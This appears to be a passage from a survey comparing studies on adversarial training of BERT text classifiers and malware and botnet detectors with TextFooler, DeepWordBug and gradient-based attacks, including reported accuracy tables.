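Adversarial training on pictures rarely teaches the model a wrong answer if the pixel changes are small. Altered text is riskier because if TextFooler changes the meaning of a review and the designer keeps the original label, the model learns the wrong answer.

Morris and colleagues tested whether stricter filtering avoids this problem. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered reviews from 9,595 film reviews, and the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. They trained BERT classifiers on the original training data plus one of the two sets. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly with TextFooler's reviews and rose slightly with TFAdjusted's. TextFooler's larger set may explain some of the difference. Neither set made the classifiers significantly harder to fool.

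Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take little compute to generate, can protect it against realistic attacks. For text, they trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings and tested against TextFooler. They also studied programs that detect malware and traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). For these programs, they generated the unrealistic examples with projected gradient descent, which ignores the constraints on real files and network traffic. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

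| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples worked as well as realistic ones for botnets, helped somewhat for text and did almost nothing for malware. Using four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference for malware and did not close the gap for text. This matters because realistic examples can be slow to produce. A realistic malware example took about 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one.

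Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences partly by comparing the direction each attack moves an input. The cosine similarity between the directions of realistic and unrealistic attacks was 0.39 for malware but between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets. It was 0.89 and 0.92 for the two text collections they measured, so direction alone can't explain why text benefited less than botnets. TextFooler's examples were also more varied than DeepWordBug's, and training on DeepWordBug's misspellings may not have prepared a model for many of them.

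Readers in a later study by some of the same researchers found most of TextFooler's reviews suspicious, so "realistic" overstates how natural they look. The text results therefore compare synonyms with misspellings, and don't show whether examples that look natural to people would protect a model better.

Training on TextFooler's examples helped in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study but not in Morris and colleagues' study. Different training procedures probably explain much of the difference. Morris and colleagues added one fixed set of altered reviews to the ordinary ones, while Dyrmishi and colleagues produced new altered texts for each round and trained only on altered texts after the first.

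Even fully natural examples may not repair a model, since retraining on human-written questions gave little protection in Li, Lei and colleagues' study.
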